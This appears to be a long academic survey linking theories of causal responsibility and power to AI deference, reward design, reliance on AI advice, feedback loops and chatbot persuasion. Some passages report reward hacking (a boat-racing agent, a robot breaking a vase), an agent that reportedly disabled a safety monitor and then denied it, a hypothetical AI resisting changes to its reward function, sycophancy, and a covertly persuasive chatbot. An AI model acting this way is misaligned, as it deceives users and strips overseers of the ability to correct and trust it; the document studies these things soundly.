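These are the Banzhaf figures. Braham and van Hees proved that a person's share equals the Banzhaf power of his actions in a voting game whose players are all the actions performed. The shares therefore match the committee's own index when everyone votes yes. If *c* votes no, *ab* is the only sufficient set, and the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

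Members' shares of causal responsibility can change rank depending on which sets of votes are counted. Suppose a committee of five passes a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote yes. If we count only the sets that are just sufficient to pass it, with no unnecessary members, member 1 belongs to one and each of the others to three, so member 1 gets 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Braham and van Hees reject this result because member 1 can pass the proposal alone, while the others can pass it only by voting together. They count every sufficient set in which a member is necessary, which gives 11/23 to member 1 and 3/23 to each of the others.

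Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation*, replies that the first count may show that the question was badly framed. In his example, the proposal is to pollute a lake. Keeping the lake clean would have required member 1 and any two of the others to vote no. Member 1 belongs to all six such groups and each of the others to three, so the same method now gives member 1 a share of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. Holler leaves open which method is better. His example creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to fine the polluters, because the polluters could argue about whether the fine is for polluting the lake or for failing to keep it clean.

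*A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover 2008), a response to an earlier version of Braham and van Hees's paper, objects to assigning shares of causation at all. Seven shareholders hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a motion needs 11, and everyone votes yes. The largest holder's share of the causation is 11/23, or about 0.478. If he buys one of the single votes and everyone votes yes again, his share falls to 17/36, or about 0.472. It falls because the other shareholders' counts have risen relative to his, even though nothing has weakened him.

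They would instead take the sufficient sets and ask in what fraction of them a voter is necessary. By this measure the largest shareholder scores 1 both before and after his purchase, because no motion can pass without him. For the committee's unanimous vote, the measures compare as follows:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
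| Felsenthal and Machover | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

They agree about the order, but *a* is two, three or three times as much of a cause as *b*, depending on the row.

In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (2025), Baron, Beebee and three colleagues take this kind of disagreement as a reason to give up degrees of causation. They imagine that one author had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Asked who contributed more, they would want to know "more what?" The answer could be time, effort or ideas, and "more causing" doesn't help. They would let blame or gratitude depend directly on whichever of these matters, without a degree of causation in between.

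March's case against power had much the same form. Once a researcher knew the hours that each party put into a school board's decision, knowing the party's power might not improve her predictions. The argument seems stronger against degrees of causation, because March's researcher could at least test whether it did, while no later vote could show whether *b*'s true share of this one was 1/5 or 1/3. But Baron and colleagues can accept every number in the table as a count of something. They deny only that any row gives the degree to which each member caused the result.

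### Software agents and robots

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) objects that Braham and van Hees use game theory instead of causal models, so they cannot handle indirect causation, where one act affects the outcome through another. This is a serious gap for AI agents that act in sequence, since each may respond to what the previous one did.

Suppose two software agents order milk for a shop. On Monday the first orders ten crates. The second will order ten on Tuesday if the fridge is empty, but the fridge still has milk, so the second agent orders none. On Wednesday the fridge breaks down and the milk spoils. The first agent's order fails the but-for test, because without it the second agent would have filled the fridge and that milk would have spoiled. The 2015 definition lets us hold the second agent's order at zero, its actual value. Without Monday's order there would then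 be no milk to spoil, so that order is a cause.

Its degree of responsibility is harder to settle. The second order was in fact zero, so holding it there requires no change, *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. But the second agent would never leave the fridge empty without placing an order. If we exclude that combination, we have to suppose that someone had switched the second agent off, which is one change, and the responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern found the same two answers for the bottle, depending on whether they allowed a situation in which an accurate thrower misses. The shop's owner should probably use 1/2, because fixing the first agent alone wouldn't have saved the milk. Engineers can also use low degrees as a sign of redundancy. If a component's responsibility for a system's success is 1/3, the system can survive any two failures.

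Research on AI agents' intentions also uses actual causation. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been just as satisfied with another action guaranteed to bring it about. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, but not to destroy the neighbor's car parked beside it. They show that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their formal models contain only one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. A model of the two milk-ordering agents would need at least two decisions.

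For robots moving among people, researchers at Delft University of Technology measure something closer to March's 1957 idea of narrowing the possible outcomes. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, count how many moves an agent *j* can still make. If *n* is that number, the influence of a group *G* on *j* is

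$$\frac{n(\text{if } G \text{ had behaved as expected}) - n(\text{as things are})}{n(\text{if } G \text{ had behaved as expected})}$$

Suppose a pedestrian has ten possible moves if a robot and a cyclist both stay put, and eight if either or both of them go. When both go, neither has any influence alone, since (8 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0, but their joint influence is (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2. An earlier version of the measure covered only individuals, so it would have missed the pair, just as the but-for test misses the two advisers.

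George and colleagues tested the group measure on a grid where an agent can stay put or move one to four squares in any of four directions, 17 moves in all. The expected behavior was always to stay put. In one test, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and crashes into four. On its own, the robot restricts the moves of three pedestrians. Under the group measure, it also restricts the other four, two jointly with one pedestrian and two jointly with another. They then simulated eight agents in 250 cases for each of three movement patterns and found that group effects depend on how the agents move and how close together they are.

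By this measure, a robot can influence a pedestrian without causing any change in her behavior. If she was going to stand still anyway, she still loses options when the robot passes. This fits the idea that restricting someone's choices is a form of power. But the measure compares the robot's action with a default, which here is staying put. A robot parked in a doorway therefore has zero influence, however many people it traps inside.

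### What the model includes and what counts as normal

Variables can do as much damage as baselines. Go back to the advisers who spoke at the same time, and add a variable *N* for "only the pilot advised closing":

$$N := P \text{ and not } F \qquad\qquad C := F \text{ or } N$$

These are the equations for the unopened letter with *N* in place of *R*. By the 2015 definition, the forecaster's advice is now a full cause and the pilot's isn't part of one. Adding the matching variable for the forecaster instead reverses the result. Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure and regards the change as a feature, because the choice of variables shows what the modeler cares about. Two advisers competing for credit would care about different things, and so might choose different variables.

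Simon's requirement that every equation describe a mechanism gives us a reason to keep *R* and exclude *N*. Opening a letter is an event that somebody could watch or prevent, whereas *N* only restates what *F* and *P* already record. But the requirement doesn't help us find what a model has left out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, although both would be better off if neither did. *Causation and Responsibility in a Complex World* (2013) reports that some students who play it ask who arranged the situation, and insist on being the District Attorney next time. If a model includes only the suspects' choices, the District Attorney is not among the causes of the outcome, even though she arranged the situation.

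Even a good set of variables may not settle what caused what. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the man survives. He survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as "the port closes if the forecaster or the pilot advises it". Under the 2015 definition, the antidote is therefore part of a cause of his survival, just as each adviser's advice is part of a cause of the closure. Most people would accept this result for the advisers but not for the antidote.

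In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causation must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of what is normal. In later work, he and Christopher Hitchcock ignore any imagined situation less normal than what happened. People don't normally poison coffee, so we can ignore a world with poison and no antidote, and the bodyguard doesn't count as a cause. It isn't unusual for an adviser to keep quiet, so the advisers still count as causes.

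This can excuse the wrong people. Suppose an inspector has signed every safety form for twenty years without reading it, and a tank he approved bursts. If "normal" means usual, a world in which he refuses to sign is less normal than the real one, so his signature isn't a cause. Defining "normal" as what he was supposed to do gives the right answer about the inspector, but an investigator then has to know people's duties before she can work out what they caused.

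Felsenthal and Machover encounter a similar problem with votes. A bill passes if *a*, *b* and *c* vote for it, or *a*, *b* and *d*, or *a*, *e* and *f*. Everyone except *f* votes yes, so *e*'s vote would have mattered only if *f* had voted yes too. They suggest that *e* bears some responsibility if voting no is as much an act as voting yes, but none if voting no is simply the default. Under the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition *e*'s vote is a cause, but under the later versions it isn't, for the same reason that the definitions differ on the loaded gun.

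The calculations can also be very hard. Chockler and Halpern cite proofs that deciding whether one event caused another, by the 2001 definition, is NP-complete when every variable has two values and harder still in general. (No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.) The problem is easier under the 2015 definition, but still hard. The measure for groups of robots is also hard to calculate, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents. Each of 8 agents could be influenced by 127 groups, and each of 31 agents by more than a billion. This matters less when the model has a simple structure. In an 11–0 vote, for example, counting the surplus gives the answer without a search through the possible changes.

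### Credit after the event and power before it

In a 2008 work cited by Braham and van Hees, Braham argued that every ascription of power is also an ascription of causation. To have power over an outcome is to be able to cause it, and to have power over a person is to be able to cause what that person does. The reverse doesn't hold, because people can cause things they had no power to bring about or prevent.

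In an example from Braham and van Hees, one firm dumps toxins 1 and 3 in a river and another dumps toxin 2. Toxin 1 kills the fish by itself, and so do toxins 2 and 3 together. The second firm could neither have killed the fish alone nor have saved them, but toxin 2 is a necessary part of a sufficient set, and its share of the causation is 1/5. Braham and van Hees therefore reject Morriss's view that a lack of power excuses people, and the second firm does seem hard to excuse.

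People who contribute equally to an outcome can also have unequal power. In another of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would override his, says nothing. They assign the order and the silence a causal share of 1/2 each, but consider the senior officer clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

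These measures can sometimes account for unused ability. Not giving an order is a value of a variable, so it can be a cause like any other. If the harbor master leaves the port open and ships sink in a storm, leaving it open is a cause of the loss. But the first condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition requires the outcome to have happened. On a calm day no ships sink, so he has caused no loss, even though he has the same power to close the port.

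The measures are also a poor guide to what people will be able to do next time. After a bill passes with the votes of *a* and *c*, *c* has a responsibility of 1 and *b* has none. A lobbyist who concluded that *c* was worth more of her time than *b* would be mistaken, because *a* can form a majority with either of them.

We could try to fix this by averaging responsibility over all the ways the committee might vote. If each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the expected responsibility for passing a bill is 3/8 for *a* and 3/16 each for *b* and *c*. This average describes the members before they vote, but it requires a probability for every combination of votes. Anyone who has those probabilities and the voting rule can calculate directly how much each member's vote changes the chance that the bill passes. Braham and van Hees say that how to measure "what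 we can do, not just what we have done" remains an open question.

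## Deference between people and AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Which instructions an AI system follows partly determines what people can do with it, and its ability to affect them depends partly on how readily they take its advice. Simon's account of authority, as following a decision without judging its merits, covers both cases.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Designers often tell an AI system what they want through a *reward function*, a rule that scores everything the system might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every act in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is costly and courts can't verify everything that matters. Designers of reward functions face similar limits.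 OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Another of their examples is a robot that scores 1 point for each box it moves across a room. In an hour it can move 10 boxes by the shortest path, or 8 if it goes around a vase. Each box moved is worth 1 dollar to the owner, and the vase is worth 50. The robot knocks over the vase because that scores higher, which leaves the owner 40 dollars worse off instead of 8 dollars better off. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, since she would expect to pay for it, lose her job or at least feel ashamed. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to consult outside norms in a similar way. They doubt that designers could install a fixed list of norms instead,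 because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

In Simon's 1951 model, the employer fills gaps in the contract by choosing what the worker does once she knows more. Later economists asked more generally who should decide what a contract leaves open, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply several of those economists' results to AI. One result is that strongly rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure takes effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, and a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers.

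The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, actual control over the decision. A manager may have the right to overrule an engineer but know too little to use it. If she learns enough to overrule him, he has less reason to investigate, because she may reject his conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI designers face the same trade-off when they decide how much information a human overseer should have.

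They acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison. Human workers bring their own aims to the job, whereas designers set an AI system's goal. But if the reward function differs from what the designers want, a system that pursues the reward in effect has a different aim from theirs, and the theory of contracts between parties with different aims becomes relevant again.

### The Model Spec as a zone of acceptance

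OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. OpenAI (2025) had already written that the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request.

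OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can:

| Kind of rule | What can override it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rule | Nothing a user or developer writes | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Objectivity |
| Guideline | An instruction or the context | Tone |

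Inside the boundaries, this is close to Simon's zone of acceptance. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one. An answer that first asks the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue on their own. If it trained them to obey only instructions it thought were good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them.

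The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more attention to situations that instructions don't address. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgment in those situations, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Most users would want that instruction but wouldn't think to write it, so it works much like an implied term in a contract.

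The model should go only so far in guessing what people want. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes allows it to point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. KIberblick notes that preferences the model infers from earlier conversations never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A model that follows these rules can advise against an instruction and then carry it out, as a good employee often does.

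But the Spec's boundaries have a different purpose from those in Simon's model. In the shop, the contract excluded the double shift so that the manager and the worker would have more to share. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the Spec's firm limits exist to protect people. Simon's model had only two parties, so it would not have stopped them from agreeing on a job that poisoned the neighbors.

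The Spec is also a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully meet, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. Constantin reports that in the week before the update, the company disclosed that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. Finding a model's actual zone of acceptance requires giving it instructions and observing what it does.

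### An employee with no other job

In the shop, the employee helped to determine the zone *X*, and this gave him some power over the manager. For an AI system, the corresponding equation is more like

$$X := h(\text{training}, \text{developer's instructions})$$

A user can't get anything outside *X*, but the company and the developer have the power to exclude it, not the system, which doesn't bargain for better terms.

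This is true even where a company encourages refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models, says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what the models do. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, draws attention to the constitution's comparison of Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. But the soldier may have learned his values from his parents and his church before he enlisted, whereas Anthropic itself trains the values on which Claude is supposed to refuse.

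A worker in Simon's model signs only if the contract leaves him at least as well off as he would be without one. An AI system has no wage, savings or offers from other firms, so it cannot make this comparison. We therefore cannot judge whether the terms are fair to a system by whether it follows instructions, even if it has interests that the terms could harm.

An AI system also has less to lose from bad work than a human professional does. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with a senior professional because clients trust professionals partly because they hold licenses they can lose and can be sued or fired. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes giving long-lived personal agents comparable stakes through contracts that cover tenure, reputation and whether the agent keeps its memory. But a contract is an incentive only if the agent's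 policy can act on it, so the proposal includes measuring the causal effect of changes in the terms on the agent's behavior, which could be zero.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a future AI system that could resist changes to its reward function, and whose designers might have to "buy out" the system before it would accept a new one. The system's bargaining power would come from its ability to obstruct its designers, whereas an employee's comes from the ability to leave.

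### How often people follow wrong advice

When an AI system gives advice and a person decides whether to take it, researchers usually measure *overreliance* and *underreliance*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions. Underreliance is rejecting correct ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials. In 20.8 percent they overrode correct advice, and in 9.7 percent they overrode incorrect advice. Dividing by how often each kind of advice came up gives the rates at which people followed it:

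| | Advice correct | Advice incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| Condition C1 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Condition C4 | 77.4% | 64.6% |

People followed wrong advice about six times in ten, and they followed right advice only about 11 percentage points more often. Varying how the interface presented the advice changed how often people followed it but did not make them any better at telling good advice from bad.

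People can learn how reliable an adviser is if they see the correct answers. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback on the true answers and adjusted their reliance to the AI system's accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, such prompt feedback may be the exception in ordinary life. Someone who takes an AI system's advice about a pension or a career may wait years to learn whether it was good.

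Some participants who follow advice will have worked out the answer for themselves and agreed, so following advice doesn't show that they failed to check it. As with the revealed-differences method for couples, a researcher needs to know where the two sides would have disagreed, and could find out by, for example, recording each participant's own answer before the advice appears. *The Decision to Verify* cites more direct evidence on checking, from an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

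### Telling deference from persuasion

Simon's fireman defers if he acts on his officer's word, and is persuaded if he acts on the officer's reasons. A record of who followed which advice can't show the difference, but an experiment could vary the recommendation and the reasons separately. Suppose people choose between two savings accounts, and these percentages choose the first:

| | No reasons | Reasons for the first account |
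| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 40% | 60% |
| AI recommends the first account | 70% | 75% |

The recommendation alone adds 30 points, which looks like deference because the people who follow it are given no argument for it. The reasons alone add 20 points, which looks like persuasion, but they add only 5 when people already have the recommendation.

The literature on explanations suggests that real reasons often don't work by persuading people in Simon's sense. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that explanations can make people accept correct and incorrect recommendations alike. If people were judging the arguments, good ones should help correct advice more than bad ones help incorrect advice. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, or the bad arguments may be convincing. The same review reports that citing sources can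 help users reject wrong answers, and that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile for them.

Another approach is to make people do some of the reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, using law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, in which some of the advice implied an answer without stating it. To get the answer from such advice, a participant must at least follow the argument.

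Deference can be reasonable, as it was for Simon's officer who left the rules on requisitions to the accountants. A saver who has seen an AI adviser get nine questions out of ten right has good reason to take its next recommendation, even though she hasn't judged that recommendation on its merits.

### What people hand over to Claude

Experiments that use questions with right answers leave out advice on what to value or how to treat a friend. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such advice in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for each. One Claude model screened out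 irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent in software development. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to send them nearly word for word.

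The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who came back and said "it wasn't me" about a message she had sent. Of the 1.5 million conversations, they found distorted actions in about 270 (0.018 percent) and distorted beliefs in about 720 (0.048 percent). These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell Claude.

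Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it first appears, because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation that wasn't severe. The large difference between conversations about relationships and those about software is probably real, but the exact rate of severe cases is less certain.

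Some of the findings closely resemble authority in Simon's sense. The researchers rated how far users treated Claude as an authority, from "you're the expert on this" to explicit submission. Conversations with potential for distortion showed signs of actual distortion more often when users deferred more. The delusional cases fit less well, because Claude mostly endorsed what users already believed, so they weren't accepting a decision it had made. None of these figures measures a causal effect, because nobody knows what the same users would have done without Claude. For example, someone who sent a message Claude scripted might otherwise have copied one from a friend.

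### Whether following good advice costs anyone power

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowerment in itself. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

The experiment with advice that was right 75 percent of the time partly supports them. Participants were right about whether to follow the advice in 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9 percent of trials. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 75 percent. At the rates in the table, deciding case by case would have been better than always following the advice only if the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time.

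On Simon's definition, the navigation system still has power over the driver, since she turns left when instructed to and would have turned right if the instruction had been different. But she chose the destination, and the directions would have been different if she had wanted to go somewhere else. In Nagel's sense, then, she has as much power over where she ends up as she ever had, and probably more. The two kinds of power have different scopes, and one can grow without reducing the other.

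This is harder to say of the user with the scripted messages. If all she wants is a date on Saturday, the script may serve her as well as a map would. But if she wants her partner to know what she thinks, choosing the words herself is part of her aim, and even an accurate guess at them doesn't achieve it.

Good results so far also don't show what would happen if the advice changed. Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to the position of a doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. A driver notices when she arrives at the wrong address and can stop using the system. But someone who gets no feedback on her pension for twenty years would keep following her AI adviser if its recommendations got worse, or if the company that trained it began to favor its own products. That company would be in the same position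 as the head office behind the shop manager's orders.

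## AI systems and their users influencing each other, 2020 to 2026

The saver who follows an AI adviser's recommendations about her pension may also change the adviser. If she rates an answer highly, the company can train the next version to give more answers like it. If she mentions that she distrusts bonds, the adviser may play them down for the rest of the conversation. The saver and the adviser then influence each other, as the minister and his civil servants did, and we can't tell from a log of the conversations alone how much influence each had.

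### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied models that change what they predict. In its example, a bank whose model predicts that an applicant will default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. When the bank later retrains the model on its records, the data include the effects of the old model.

Suppose 70 percent of high-risk borrowers and 30 percent of low-risk borrowers would default if the bank charged everyone the same. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the high-risk group and 0.5 − θ for the low-risk group. Interest rates follow the predictions, so the high-risk group's actual default rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the low-risk group's is 0.3 − 0.2θ. Each retraining then gives

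$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

The first model, fitted to records from before the bank used any predictions, has θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70 percent of the high-risk group will default. Once the bank uses it, 74 percent default. The second model predicts 74 percent, but 74.8 percent default. The predicted and actual rates eventually settle at 75 percent.

This is a *performatively stable* point, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that this model's own use produces:

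$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here *D*(θ) is the distribution of data once the bank uses θ, and ℓ is the prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues point out that, in causal terms, *D*(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. At the stable point, an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the bank itself caused 5 of the 75 percentage points.

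A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In the example, θ = 1/3 gives the lowest average squared error, 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. At that value, the bank predicts that 83 percent of the high-risk group will default, and 77 percent do. The prediction is too high, but the error is lower because outcomes far from fifty-fifty are easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore do better to exaggerate the risk and cause more defaults.

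Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the model don't change the data too much. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods for finding a stable point settle on the model with the largest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews remedies that include slowing retraining to prevent large jumps. This may help a model reach a stable point, but it doesn't ensure that the model has low error there.

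### From biased people to a biased model and back

The bank's borrowers respond to interest rates, but people can also pick up a model's errors of judgment. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in three steps:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.
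2. The researchers trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new groups.
3. Fifty new people judged groups of faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their own first answers were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they met the classifier and 56.3 percent while they worked with it. In the last block of trials the figure was 61 percent.

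The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If answers are random except that 53 percent are "sad", the best guess for every group is "sad". When the researchers trained the classifier on labels like that, it classified every group as sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points.

In a parallel chain with people in place of the classifier, the bias hardly changed. The researchers also misled some participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI system. The increases in "more sad" answers, in percentage points, were:

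| Source of the answers | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

So both the classifier's answers and the belief that they came from AI contributed. That belief can also help people. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. They thought it had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

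Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they ran the loop only once. The third step used different people from the first, and nobody retrained the classifier on their answers. The bias grew from 3 points to 6 over one full turn. If it doubled with each turn, it would pass the maximum of 50 on the fifth, so its growth would have to slow at some point, but the experiment can't show when. People working alone also lost most of their initial bias with practice, which might limit the growth.

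An AI system's influence may continue after people stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with help from a system that was wrong about one kind of sample, then classified more without it, to test whether they would keep making its mistakes. As the title indicates, warning people about the risk of AI error reduced how much of the bias they adopted.

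Adding people to a network of AI systems can also weaken a feedback loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarized in mixed networks. It also cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups balanced diversity and creativity better.

### Influence within a conversation

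Chatbots can respond to a user immediately, without retraining. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites one set of medical and mathematical questions on which models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure both directions at once. They had 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and a language model marked which messages endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each such message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. Strength and average influence are in log-odds, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds of a delusional message:

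| Direction | Strength | Turns until half has faded | Average influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user has the stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but it fades so fast that the chatbot's effect on the user is larger after about two turns. Which of them has more influence therefore depends on when the effect is measured, and the averages for the two directions are too uncertain to rank with confidence. The chatbot's effect on itself has the largest average. Once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so.

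A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse. This is evidence for a loop, but not proof. Suppose a user stops sleeping and becomes more delusional over several days. The chatbot's replies may reflect signs of this that the yes-or-no labels on his messages miss, and so help to predict his later messages even if they had no effect on him. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that order in time can't establish cause, and explain that an experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical.

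Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, could assign people to groups at random because they studied something milder. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had their answers to a personal survey, and a third's had neither. People's reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose over the sessions in every group, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session in the group without personalization. The two groups with personalized chatbots started out less willing than the third, but willingness rose faster in the survey group, which partly caught up.

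The comparison between groups is a proper experiment, but the rise over time has no control group, because everybody had five sessions. The rise could partly reflect growing familiarity with the questionnaire, but it is also what we would expect if using an adviser makes people rely on it more.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that controls a chatbot might want to use people's reliance on it to change their politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks,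 after which one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Shift on a three-question scale | Shift in support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The smaller shift is barely distinguishable from zero on the three-question scale and indistinguishable from zero on the single question. One reason the shift is so small is that few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of them, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the covert arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much less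 persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

Random assignment removes one direction of influence, much as the prime minister's order did for the minister. The researchers decided what the chatbot would try to do, so differences between the groups reflect its effect on users rather than the users' effect on it. This makes the result much better evidence of one-way influence than any chat log.

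The experiment can't show where a feedback loop between a chatbot and its users would end up, because the covert instructions stayed the same however users reacted. A company that retrained its chatbot on those reactions might find more persuasive openings, or might learn that people dislike the arguments and drop them. People in the covert group were less willing to keep using the service. In ordinary life this would have reduced their exposure, but during the experiment it couldn't do so by much, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

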